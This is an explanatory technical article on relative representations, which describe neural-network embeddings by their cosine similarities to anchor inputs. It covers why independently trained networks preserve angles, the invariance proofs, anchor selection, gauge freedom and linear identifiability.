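# Relative representations: why independently trained networks preserve angles between embeddings, and what that makes possible

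## Why two trained networks cannot read each other's embeddings

A relative representation describes an input to a neural network by its similarity to a fixed list of other inputs, called anchors. It replaces the vectors of numbers that the network computes internally, which are hard to compare across networks. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues proposed the technique in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2022), after noticing that when they trained the same network several times on the same data, the internal vectors differed each time but the angles between them hardly changed. Researchers have since used this regularity to compare models, to join parts of models that were not trained together, and to transfer tools built for one language model to another.

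### Embeddings and latent spaces

A neural network turns an input into a prediction through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding of the input. For example, an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, enters a network as 784 numbers, one for each pixel, and a layer of 100 units turns it into a vector of length 100. A layer's embeddings lie in a vector space called its latent space, and training tends to place inputs that are similar for the task close together in that space.

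An embedding's coordinates usually mean little on their own. Maiorca (2026) imagines two image classifiers of about equal accuracy in his doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*. One encodes a Persian cat as 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other as 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. Nobody could tell from the two lists that they represent the same cat.

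The problem is easy to see in an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses an image into a short vector and whose decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. Moschella and colleagues trained one on MNIST several times from scratch, with the vector (the bottleneck) limited to two numbers. Each image then becomes a point on a plane, so a plot can show the whole latent space. The plots from different runs look like rotated copies of one another. The points change position from run to run, but the distances between them stay roughly the same.

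The embeddings differ because training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a shuffled order. Settings such as the learning rate also affect the result. Nothing in the task favours a particular orientation of the cloud of embeddings. If you rotate the whole cloud by 90 degrees and rotate the decoder's first layer of weights to match, the autoencoder rebuilds every image exactly as before.

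Moschella and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional experiment with a high-dimensional bottleneck. They plotted the results using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points spreads out most. The plots matched when they fitted PCA to each run separately, but differed when they fitted it to the first run and applied the same projection to the others. The embeddings had kept the same shape across runs but were oriented differently.

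All this matters as soon as someone tries to reuse a part. Stitching means feeding the embeddings of one model into a later part of another. With $E_1$ for the encoder of the first model and $D_2$ for the decoder of the second, the stitched model computes

$$\hat{x} = D_2\big(T(E_1(x))\big),$$

where $T$ is whatever translation step sits between them. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 with a $T$ that they trained for the purpose. Zero-shot stitching allows no further training of any part. If $T$ does nothing at all, and the two halves come from different runs, the stitched autoencoder rebuilds the images wrongly, even though each half works well with its own partner.

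### Angles, and the maps that keep them

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Dividing it by the product of the two lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Suppose network A gives two images the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their inner product is 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Suppose network B has the same arrangement rotated by a quarter turn, giving (−4, 3) and (−3, 4). The cosine similarity within B is also 0.96. But the cosine similarity between A's and B's embeddings of the first image is 0, as one would expect for two unrelated things. Embeddings from different networks therefore cannot be compared meaningfully until their axes are aligned,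 even when the similarities within each network match.

The Gram matrix of a network's embeddings is $K = XX^\top$, where the rows of $X$ are the embeddings of $n$ inputs. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of embeddings $i$ and $j$. For both A and B above, the diagonal entries are 25 and the off-diagonal entries are 24. The size of $K$ depends only on the number of inputs, so we can use it to compare a network with 512 dimensions to one with 2,048.

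How much two latent spaces have in common depends on the kind of map needed to turn one into the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes the usual classes of map. Of the four that matter most here, each contains the one before it.

| Class of map | What it does to an embedding $x$ | Distances | Angles |
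|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $xQ$, with $Q^\top Q = I$ (a rotation or reflection) | kept | kept |
| Orthogonal with rescaling | $a\,xQ$, with $a > 0$ | all multiplied by $a$ | kept |
| Invertible linear | $xA$ | not kept in general | not kept in general |
| Affine | $xA + b$ | not kept in general | not kept in general |

An orthogonal map preserves the Gram matrix, because $XQ(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Conversely, if two networks of the same width have the same Gram matrix, some orthogonal map carries the embeddings of one exactly onto those of the other. Linear and affine maps preserve much less. Straight lines stay straight, parallel lines stay parallel, and two groups of points that a flat boundary can separate remain separable, but angles can change a lot. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Stretching the first axis by a factor of three turns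 them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are only 37 degrees apart. Adding the constant vector (2, 0) to the original pair gives the same result. A pure shift preserves every distance between points but still changes the angles, because cosine similarity measures angles from the origin.

The more kinds of map we allow between two networks' embeddings, the weaker the evidence that finding one gives of any similarity between the networks. In an extreme case, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity score that ignores all invertible linear maps can't distinguish between layers with at least as many units as there are input examples. As long as the embeddings are linearly independent, every such layer gets the same score, whatever the network has learned.

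Kornblith and colleagues also gave a reason to expect rotations in particular. The next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map $A$ by absorbing its inverse, so a network can give the same outputs whether a layer's activations are rotated or stretched. But a fixed rotation, unlike an arbitrary stretch, also leaves the distribution of possible training paths unchanged, because initial weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution have no preferred direction. A rotation between two runs is therefore unsurprising, but whether they differ by *only* a rotation remains open and is harder to establish.

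### Two scores for comparing latent spaces

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks, measures how well two Gram matrices agree. First subtract the average embedding from each network's embeddings, then compute the Gram matrices $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \tilde K, \tilde L\rangle}{\|\tilde K\|\,\|\tilde L\|},$$

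where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the bottom line divides by the overall size of each matrix. It is cosine similarity once more, applied this time to two whole tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and the centring step makes it ignore shifts as well, but a general linear map will change it.

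Kornblith and colleagues checked whether those are sensible things to ignore. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tried to find each layer's counterpart in another copy by picking the layer with the highest score. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method that ignores every invertible linear map, managed 10.6% at best. (On transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the older method also did well, so the gap is not universal.)

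However, a few dominant directions in the latent space can produce a high CKA, because the score weights each direction by how much the embeddings vary along it. In the 64-unit layer just before the output of the CIFAR-10 networks, Kornblith and colleagues found that two copies shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, which is also the number of classes.

Neighbour overlap asks for less than CKA. For each input $i$, list the $k$ inputs with the closest embeddings in model A, call that set $N_k^A(i)$, do the same in model B, and take the average share that the lists have in common:

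$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Two latent spaces can score well on neighbour overlap while disagreeing about everything beyond the nearest neighbours. Some researchers use a variant, the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs that appear in either list. If five out of ten neighbours match, the plain overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard score is 0.33, so comparing figures from different papers requires checking which measure each one uses.

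### The idea before 2022

The idea of comparing networks by the relations among their embeddings came from a dispute in philosophy. Paul Churchland had argued that the meaning of a mental state lies in its position in a space of neural activation. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could say when two people's spaces were the same, since the dimensions might differ in number and meaning. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied that the dimensions need not match as long as the distances between the points do. They computed the distance between every pair of activation vectors in each of two networks, then correlated the two lists of distances.

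Laakso and Cottrell trained tiny networks, each with three hidden units, to sort 627 light readings from colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Among networks that differed only in their random initial weights, the correlations were all above 0.87. When they varied the number of hidden units from three to ten, the average correlation between networks was still 0.93. The correlation between the hidden layer and the raw input was just 0.23, so the networks were not similar merely because they all copied their input. However, five well-separated clusters may leave little room for networks to differ. In the second experiment, networks that received the readings in a very different encoding had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the others, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.

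Neuroscientists had a similar problem when comparing computer models with brains, since no one knows which unit of a model corresponds to which cell or scanner reading. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) suggested comparing tables of how dissimilar the activity patterns are for each pair of stimuli, rather than the patterns themselves. These tables have the same form whether they come from a brain scan, an electrode or a model, and the method became widely used under the paper's name.

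In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) trained word embeddings separately on English and Spanish text and found that the words for numbers and animals formed similar patterns in the two spaces. They took the 5,000 most frequent English words with their Spanish translations and looked for the matrix $W$ that minimises $\sum_i \|Wx_i - z_i\|^2$, where $x_i$ is an English word's embedding and $z_i$ its translation's. They then tested $W$ on the next 1,000 words. With several billion words of training text, the Spanish word nearest to $Wx$ was the correct translation 53% of the time, and the correct translation was among the nearest five 75% of the time.

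Mikolov and colleagues showed that a *linear* map between the two spaces works fairly well. They described the relation as a rotation and scaling, and people often cite the paper as early evidence of shared angles, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests. They put no constraint on $W$, so it could stretch some directions more than others. On a smaller set of texts, their best English-to-Spanish results came from 800-dimensional English vectors and 200-dimensional Spanish ones, and no map from 800 dimensions to 200 can preserve all angles. They also rotated the vectors by hand in their well-known picture of the two languages to emphasize the similarity.

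Two years later, Olah observed in a blog post, *Visualizing Representations* (2015), that every training run gives a new representation, and that two fundamentally similar networks may differ because two neurons have swapped places or because the whole representation is rotated or flipped. Olah therefore described each network by its table of distances between inputs, which these changes do not affect, and drew a map of many MNIST networks that placed those with similar tables close together. Moschella and colleagues credit this post as the first, to their knowledge, to acknowledge the behaviour. Laakso and Cottrell seem to have the better claim, since they had measured it seventeen years before Olah's post.

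### The claim of 2022

What Moschella and colleagues added was a precise statement and a way to exploit it. Their paper, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, treats the random factors in training as the source of a transformation $T$ of the latent space. If one run gives input $x$ the embedding $E(x)$, another gives it $T E(x)$. The claim is that, for every pair of inputs,

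$$\angle\big(E(x_i),\,E(x_j)\big) = \angle\big(T E(x_i),\,T E(x_j)\big).$$

In terms of the classes above, $T$ is an orthogonal map, perhaps with rescaling, so it does not include shifts. Moschella and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that networks commonly include normalisation steps that centre the latent space. The two-dimensional picture therefore supports the claim a little less directly than it appears to. It shows that distances are alike, but equal distances guarantee equal angles only if the clouds also share a centre.

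The claim covers only runs that share "the same data and modeling choices". Much of the interest in the method is in joining networks with different architectures or networks trained on different languages, and several of the paper's experiments do this. The claim doesn't cover those cases, so Moschella and colleagues rely on a looser premise, that networks which perform well on similar tasks and data learn similar latent spaces. They note that other researchers still dispute this premise and that it lacks a strong theoretical justification.

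Even under that condition, the paper does not prove that angles stay constant. The abstract reports this as an observation, and the method section introduces it as a "core assumption", which it says might seem too restrictive but arises in several practical settings. The paper attributes the constancy to the implicit biases of optimisation, meaning the tendency of training to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, but gives no derivation.

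## How a relative representation is computed and what it preserves

Moschella and colleagues avoid having to align two networks' axes because they compare only lists of similarities to the anchors, never coordinates.

### The procedure

The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose $m$ inputs as anchors and fix their order.
2. Run the anchors through the network to get their embeddings $a_1, \dots, a_m$.
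3. Run the input of interest through the same network to get its embedding $x$.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of $x$ with each anchor and list the results in the fixed order.

The list is the relative representation of the input:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(x,a_1),\ \cos(x,a_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(x,a_m)\big).$$

For a second network, we repeat steps 2 to 4 with the same anchors in the same order. The two networks may embed an anchor very differently, but the $j$-th number in both lists refers to the same anchor. Both lists have $m$ numbers, whatever the widths of the networks. For example, Moschella and colleagues used 500 anchors to compare two image networks whose embeddings have 384 and 768 dimensions.

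Computing a relative representation requires no training. You can also train a network with the calculation built in as a layer, but the anchors' embeddings then change as the weights change, so the network has to keep recomputing them.

Each network uses only its own embeddings of the anchors. Maiorca points out in his thesis that this scales well, since ten networks need ten such calculations, while fitting a separate map for every pair would take 45. But a decoder trained on ordinary embeddings doesn't work on relative representations, so someone has to train a decoder on relative representations first.

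Two networks that take different kinds of input, such as English and Japanese text, cannot share anchors, but they can use parallel anchors, which are matched pairs such as a sentence and its translation. For networks that read product reviews in English, Spanish, French and Japanese, Moschella and colleagues tried two sources of parallel anchors. One was a set of English reviews translated with Google Sheets' built-in function. The other was Wikipedia, from which they randomly drew 768 of the 3,338 sentences they found in all four languages. The Wikipedia sentences are out-of-distribution anchors, since they look nothing like product reviews. The formula can use such anchors as long as the network can represent them sensibly.

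### Which changes leave it the same

In a two-dimensional latent space with anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), an input's embedding at (3, 4) has length 5. Its cosine similarities with the anchors are 3/5 and 4/5, so the input's relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). The table shows what happens when the whole space changes, including the anchors.

| Change to the space | Anchors | Input | Relative representation |
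|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Turn by 90 degrees and double | (0, 2) and (−2, 0) | (−8, 6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Shift by (1, 0) | (2, 0) and (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0.71, 1.00) |
| Double the first axis only | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (6, 4) | (0.83, 0.55) |

The second row is an instance of a general rule. Write embeddings as columns, let $Q$ be an orthogonal map, so that $Q^\top Q = I$, and let $c$ be a positive number. Then

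$$\cos(cQx,\,cQa) = \frac{c^2\,x^\top Q^\top Q\,a}{c\|Qx\|\;c\|Qa\|} = \frac{x^\top a}{\|x\|\,\|a\|} = \cos(x,a),$$

because $Q$ preserves lengths and the factors of $c$ cancel. Every entry of the relative representation therefore stays the same. The factors would also cancel if each embedding had its own $c$, so the rule covers more than a uniform rescaling. It also holds when $Q$ places the embeddings in a larger space without distorting them, which is how networks of different widths can agree exactly.

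The rule doesn't apply to the last two rows. If training allows networks to differ by stretches as well as rotations, their relative representations based on cosine similarity will not match.

### Why the embeddings should be centred

A large shift does more damage than the small one in the table. Shifting the same space by (100, 0) changes the relative representation to (0.999, 1.000). Any other input near the original origin would get almost the same numbers, differing only in the later decimals, because all the vectors now point nearly along the shift.

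In some real networks, the embeddings are not centred on zero and point in similar directions. *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between the embeddings that an English version of the language model RoBERTa gives to different sentences. The original paper relied on normalisation layers to centre the latent space, but the normalisation layers in transformers subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates, which does not bring the average embedding to zero. Maiorca and colleagues therefore subtract the average embedding before they compute any angles.

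Centring makes the relative representation ignore shifts, because a shift moves the average embedding by the same amount as every other embedding. But the relative representation then no longer ignores rescaling each embedding by its own factor, since separate factors would change the average. The averages for the two networks have to be over corresponding inputs. If those inputs are just the anchors, the centred anchors add up to zero, so $m$ of them span at most $m-1$ dimensions. In the example, the centred anchors are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). They point in opposite directions, so the second number in every relative representation is the first with its sign flipped. Averaging over a larger set of inputs usually avoids this.

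Centring also puts the origin in the middle of the cloud of embeddings. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* that cosine similarity is unreliable for embeddings close to the origin. Moving the vector (1, 0) sideways by 0.01 turns it by about 0.6 degrees, but the same move turns (0.01, 0) by 45 degrees.

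### Recovering the embedding

Scale the anchors to unit length and stack them as the rows of a matrix $A$, which has $m$ rows and $d$ columns for a latent space of $d$ dimensions. For an embedding $x$ of unit length, the relative representation is then simply

$$r = Ax.$$

If the anchors span the whole space, meaning that $A$ has rank $d$, its pseudoinverse $A^+ = (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$ recovers the embedding exactly:

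$$A^+ r = (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top A\,x = x.$$

An embedding has the same relative representation as its unit-length version, so only its length is lost. In the example, $A$ is the identity matrix, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both have the relative representation (0.6, 0.8), which is the unit vector in their direction.

With fewer than $d$ independent anchors, some information about direction is lost too. If the only anchor is (1, 0), then (3, 4) and (3, −4) both get the value 0.6. The anchors determine the part of $x$ that lies in their span and, since $x$ has unit length, the length of the remaining part, but not its direction. If one dimension is missing, there are two candidates for $x$, which are mirror images of each other, and if more are missing, there are infinitely many.

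The requirement is milder in practice because a network's embeddings often occupy far fewer than $d$ dimensions. Anchors drawn from the same data lie in the same subspace, and the pseudoinverse recovers any unit embedding in their span, even if $A$ has rank below $d$.

Other similarity functions preserve different information. Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization*, note that with Euclidean distance, an embedding $x$ can be recovered exactly, including its length, when there are more anchors than dimensions. Subtracting the squared distance to one anchor from the squared distance to another cancels $\|x\|^2$ and leaves a linear equation in $x$. In $d$ dimensions, $d+1$ anchors in general position therefore give $d$ equations, enough to solve for every coordinate. But distances change when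 the space is rescaled, so this version is no longer invariant to rescaling.

### Does the length matter?

A classifier can often do without the length of an embedding. If its last step multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights, doubling the embedding doubles every class's score, so the same class still scores highest. Bias terms and nonlinear layers remove this guarantee, so Maiorca and colleagues tested the effect of length directly. They set all embeddings at one layer of RoBERTa to the same length, varied that length, and measured the accuracy of a classifier later in the network. Accuracy held up under rescaling, even at the internal layers. It also held up in small classifiers without normalisation layers, trained on image embeddings, if they used a standard activation function such as ReLU or tanh. With a cosine as the activation function, accuracy rose and fell as the length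 changed.

Moschella and colleagues also trained whole networks with and without relative representations. On CIFAR-10, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) was 87.7 with relative representations and 87.9 without. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the scores were 66.7 and 68.9. Autoencoders lost more performance, with an average reconstruction error across four image datasets about three quarters higher with relative representations, even though they had as many anchors as latent dimensions. Discarding the embeddings' lengths may explain part of this, but the experiment did not separate it from other causes, such as anchors that nearly duplicate one another. Svendsen and colleagues argue that length can carry useful information, such as the network's confidence in the features it has detected.

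### What a match between two networks proves

Under the invariance rule, two latent spaces related by an orthogonal map have matching relative representations. The converse also holds if the anchors span both latent spaces. In that case, if two networks give every input, including the anchors, the same relative representation, their unit-length embeddings differ by an orthogonal map.

To prove it, scale all embeddings to unit length. Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the two networks' embeddings of anchor $j$, and let $x$ and $y$ be their embeddings of some other input. The anchors' own relative representations match, so $a_i \cdot a_j = b_i \cdot b_j$ for every pair. Let $Q$ be the linear map that sends each $a_j$ to $b_j$. (Such a map exists even if some anchors are combinations of others, because equal inner products force the same combinations to hold in both networks.) Since the anchors span the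 space, any two vectors are combinations $u = \sum_i \alpha_i a_i$ and $v = \sum_j \beta_j a_j$, and

$$Qu\cdot Qv = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\beta_j\, b_i\cdot b_j = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\beta_j\, a_i\cdot a_j = u\cdot v.$$

So $Q$ preserves all inner products, which makes it orthogonal. It remains to check the other input. Its relative representations match, so for every anchor

$$y\cdot b_j = x\cdot a_j = Qx\cdot Qa_j = Qx\cdot b_j.$$

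The difference $y - Qx$ is therefore perpendicular to every $b_j$. Since the $b_j$ span the second space, the difference is zero, so $y = Qx$.

Comparing relative representations therefore tests whether two networks preserve angles, but the test can miss differences if there are too few anchors. Suppose the only anchor is at (1, 0) in both networks. One network places two inputs at (3, 4) and (3, −4), while the other places both at (3, 4). All the relative representations equal 0.6, yet the angle between the two inputs is 106 degrees in the first network and zero in the second.

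Real networks never match exactly, and a high average similarity between their lists can mislead. Moschella and colleagues compared two vision transformers on CIFAR-10 images and found an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between each image's two relative representations. But when they used an image's list from one network to search for the same image among the other network's lists, the mean reciprocal rank was only about 0.3. This score averages one divided by the position of the right answer, so it would be 1 if the right image always came first and 0.33 if it always came third. The lists for different images must have been nearly as similar as the lists for the same image, so a fair test has to compare the similarity of matching inputs with that of mismatched ones.

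The angles *between* relative representations generally differ from the angles between the original embeddings. For two unit embeddings $x$ and $x'$, the inner product of their relative representations is $x^\top A^\top A\,x'$, which equals $x^\top x'$ for every pair only if $A^\top A = I$. A set of anchors that satisfies this condition is called a Parseval frame in frame theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such redundant sets of reference vectors. *The equal norm Grassmannian* (2026) notes that the condition is equivalent to preserving the geometry of the space. Adding a third anchor at (1, 1) to the example violates the condition. The perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have the relative representations (1, 0, 0.71) and (0, 1, 0.71), which are about 71 degrees apart.

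Maiorca's thesis measures the distortion on English word embeddings. The similarities between words before and after the conversion had a correlation of 0.79 for FastText and 0.78 for Word2Vec. Replacing $A$ with $A(A^\top A)^{-1/2}$ removes the distortion when the anchors span the space. *Semantic Channel Equalization Strategies for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2025) normalises its anchors to form a Parseval frame, so that a transmitter and a receiver with different networks can exchange embeddings.

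### How many anchors, and which ones

Each anchor adds one number to the relative representation, but that number adds new information only if the anchor's embedding points in a new direction. If every anchor is the same input, the representation is a single number repeated.

Nearly parallel anchors also make the recovered embedding sensitive to small errors. Suppose two unit anchors in a plane have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so they are about 8 degrees apart. They span the plane, so the pseudoinverse exists, but an error of 0.01 in the relative representation can become an error of 0.1 in the recovered embedding. With perpendicular anchors, the error would stay at 0.01. The condition number of $A$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, measures this sensitivity. It is 1 for the perpendicular pair and about 14 for the nearly parallel pair.

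To keep the condition number low, Maiorca and colleagues prune their anchors with farthest point sampling. This method repeatedly adds the anchor least aligned with those already chosen, and stops when every remaining candidate is too close to one of them. An anchor that points in the opposite direction to a chosen one counts as close, because it would give the same number with the sign flipped. When they used the pseudoinverse to connect language models to one another's classifiers on a set of questions, they got the best results with few anchors and a low condition number.

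Moschella and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they trained a classifier on relative representations from a frozen image network, accuracy kept rising as they added anchors. The two results are probably compatible, because a trained classifier can learn to give little weight to redundant anchors, while a pseudoinverse amplifies the noise in them. When they trained the whole network on a citation graph using relative representations, adding anchors did not always help, and some runs collapsed. They also noticed that, of four image networks, RexNet had the decoders that worked worst with other encoders and was the only one with more dimensions than anchors. This fits the rank condition, but RexNet was also the only one that was not a vision transformer.

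Random sampling is a reasonable default for choosing anchors. Moschella and colleagues compared it with farthest point sampling and with k-means, which groups the embeddings into clusters and takes the word or image nearest to each centre. In searches from FastText to Word2Vec embeddings of about 20,000 words, all three methods gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.94. Taking the anchors from the 1,000 most frequent words, after skipping 400 that were mostly words like "the", reduced the score to 0.84. The choice mattered more for the two vision transformers, where farthest point sampling raised the score from 0.27 to 0.37 in one direction and from 0.30 to 0.39 in the other. For classification, Moschella and colleagues also recommend drawing anchors from every class.

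An anchor does not have to be a single input. Hüttebräucker and colleagues cluster one network's embeddings and pick a few random inputs from each cluster. Every network then makes an anchor for each cluster by averaging its own embeddings of the chosen inputs. The cluster centres themselves can't be anchors because they exist only in the first network's latent space. The invariance proof still applies to the averages, because an orthogonal map sends the average of several vectors to the average of the mapped vectors. Svendsen and colleagues learn the weights of such averages and replace cosine similarity with a similarity computed after whitening, while *ReLATE* (2026) learns the anchor vectors directly.

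### Kernels and dissimilarities

Describing objects by their similarity to reference objects is much older than the 2022 paper. A kernel, such as cosine similarity, is a similarity function that equals an inner product in some space of features. Kernel classifiers, such as support vector machines, score an input by adding up its similarities to training examples, each multiplied by a learned weight. This is the same as a linear classifier on a relative representation whose anchors are the training examples. Moschella and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, but note that their method has no learned parameters and that it writes out the list of similarities, which kernel methods normally avoid.

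Kernel theory also suggests why randomly chosen anchors might be enough. In *Kernels as Features*, Balcan, Blum and Vempala (2006) showed how to turn a kernel into an explicit set of features by evaluating it on random unlabelled examples. If the kernel separates two classes with a margin $\gamma$, about $1/\gamma^2$ features, up to logarithmic factors, keep the classes approximately separable. This number depends on the margin and not on the dimension of the space, so a set of anchors too small to recover the embeddings may still be large enough to classify them.

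The similarity function doesn't have to be a kernel. *Similarity Learning for Provably Accurate Sparse Linear Classification* (2012) builds on a 2008 theory in which a linear classifier works on similarities to a set of "landmarks". In that theory, the similarity function must suit the task but need not correspond to an inner product or even be symmetric.

Research on dissimilarity-based classification comes closest to relative representations. In *A Generalized Kernel Approach to Dissimilarity-based Classification*, Pekalska, Paclik and Duin (2001) described objects by how much they differ from other objects, instead of by the usual features. *Prototype selection for dissimilarity-based classifiers*, a later paper by the same researchers, studies how to choose a small "representation set" of prototypes, which is the same problem as choosing anchors. *Supervised Classification* (2017), an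 overview of the field, contrasts "absolute measurements" of an object with "relative measurements" against prototypes. *The Approximation of the Dissimilarity Projection* (2015) states that, in general, an object cannot be reconstructed from its dissimilarities to prototypes. For cosine similarity, the pseudoinverse gives a more precise answer about what can be reconstructed.

All this earlier work uses a single similarity function for every object, to classify objects that are hard to describe with features. Moschella and colleagues compute the similarities separately in two networks and expect the two lists to agree. The older theory gives no reason to expect this, because it assumes the similarity function is given, whereas here each network learns its own.

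## Theory: what the training loss leaves undetermined

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The loss usually depends only on the outputs, and two networks can have exactly the same outputs but very different angles between their embeddings. So the loss usually doesn't determine these angles, and we need a further explanation of why relative representations match across networks.

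### Gauge freedom

Let $h(x)$ be the embedding of an input at the last hidden layer and $W$ the matrix of output weights. The network's scores for the possible labels, called logits, are $Wh(x)$. Multiplying the embeddings by an invertible matrix $V$ need not change the logits, because the output weights can absorb its inverse:

$$(WV^{-1})\,(Vh(x)) = Wh(x).$$

Researchers call this gauge freedom, after the term in physics for changes of description that make no observable difference.

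For example, the matrix $V = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ turns the perpendicular embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are only 53 degrees apart. If a class has output weights (3, 1), its scores for the two original embeddings are 4 and 2. The new embeddings give the same scores if the weights are changed to (1.5, 1).

An ordinary network can make this kind of change without new parts. Many layers end with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. A ReLU layer can't produce every $Vh(x)$, since mixing coordinates may give negative numbers, but rescaling units by different amounts is enough to change angles.

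The inner product of $Vu$ and $Vv$ is $u^\top V^\top V v$. So $V$ preserves all angles only if $V^\top V$ is a multiple of the identity, which means $V$ is an orthogonal map times a scalar.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how large the changes can be. Cain trained a small network on handwritten digits, applied an invertible map to its hidden layer and put the inverse into the output weights. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two embeddings changed by 0.13 on average. The Jaccard similarity between an input's ten nearest neighbours before and after was 0.72, so roughly 84% of the neighbours stayed. In a CIFAR-10 network, a map whose largest stretch was 20 times its smallest gave 37% of the images a new nearest neighbour. Cain inserted these maps by hand, so the figures measure how much angles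 can vary for fixed outputs, not how much they vary between training runs.

### What identical outputs determine

Two networks with identical outputs might differ by something worse than an invertible linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for a broad family of models they cannot. The models in this family compute the probability of label $y$ as

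$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_y\cdot h(x))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(w_{y'}\cdot h(x))},$$

where $w_y$ is the vector of output weights for that label. The family includes ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The theorem is called linear identifiability because the output probabilities identify the embeddings up to an invertible linear map.

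The proof is short. Suppose two models with $M$-dimensional embeddings $h$ and $h'$ give every label the same probability for every input. Pick two labels $a$ and $b$. Dividing $p(a\mid x)$ by $p(b\mid x)$ cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot h(x) = \log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)} = (w'_a - w'_b)\cdot h'(x).$$

This is one linear equation connecting the two embeddings. Repeat it for $M$ pairs of labels, and stack the difference vectors as the rows of two square matrices $D$ and $D'$. Then $D\,h(x) = D'\,h'(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

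$$h'(x) = D'^{-1}D\,h(x).$$

The matrix $D'^{-1}D$ is invertible and does not depend on the input, so it is the linear map that the theorem promises. (If the output layer also adds a bias to each score, the same steps give an affine map.)

The proof needs $M$ pairs of labels whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. It ensures that the outputs depend on every direction of the $M$-dimensional latent space. Since $K$ labels give at most $K-1$ independent differences, a classifier needs at least $M+1$ classes. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768-dimensional embeddings and about 50,000 tokens, which is more than enough. A CIFAR-10 network with 64 units before its output has too few classes, because ten classes give at most nine independent differences and leave at least 55 dimensions unconstrained by the outputs.

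Linear identifiability is much weaker than the preservation of angles. The map $D'^{-1}D$ may be a rotation, but it may also be $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, which changes angles. A better proof could not rule such maps out, because for every invertible linear map, gauge freedom gives two models whose embeddings differ by that map and whose outputs are identical. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), which studies why different models converge on similar representations, likewise concludes that next-token prediction determines embeddings "at best up to an invertible linear map, not a rotation".

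The experiments of Roeder and colleagues support the theorem but have the same limit. They measure similarity with canonical correlation analysis, which gives the same result after any invertible linear map, so they cannot show whether angles agree. The team ran the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layer's embeddings were much more correlated across models than those of three earlier layers. In networks trained on patches of CIFAR-10 images, the correlation rose with training time, the amount of data and the size of the network.

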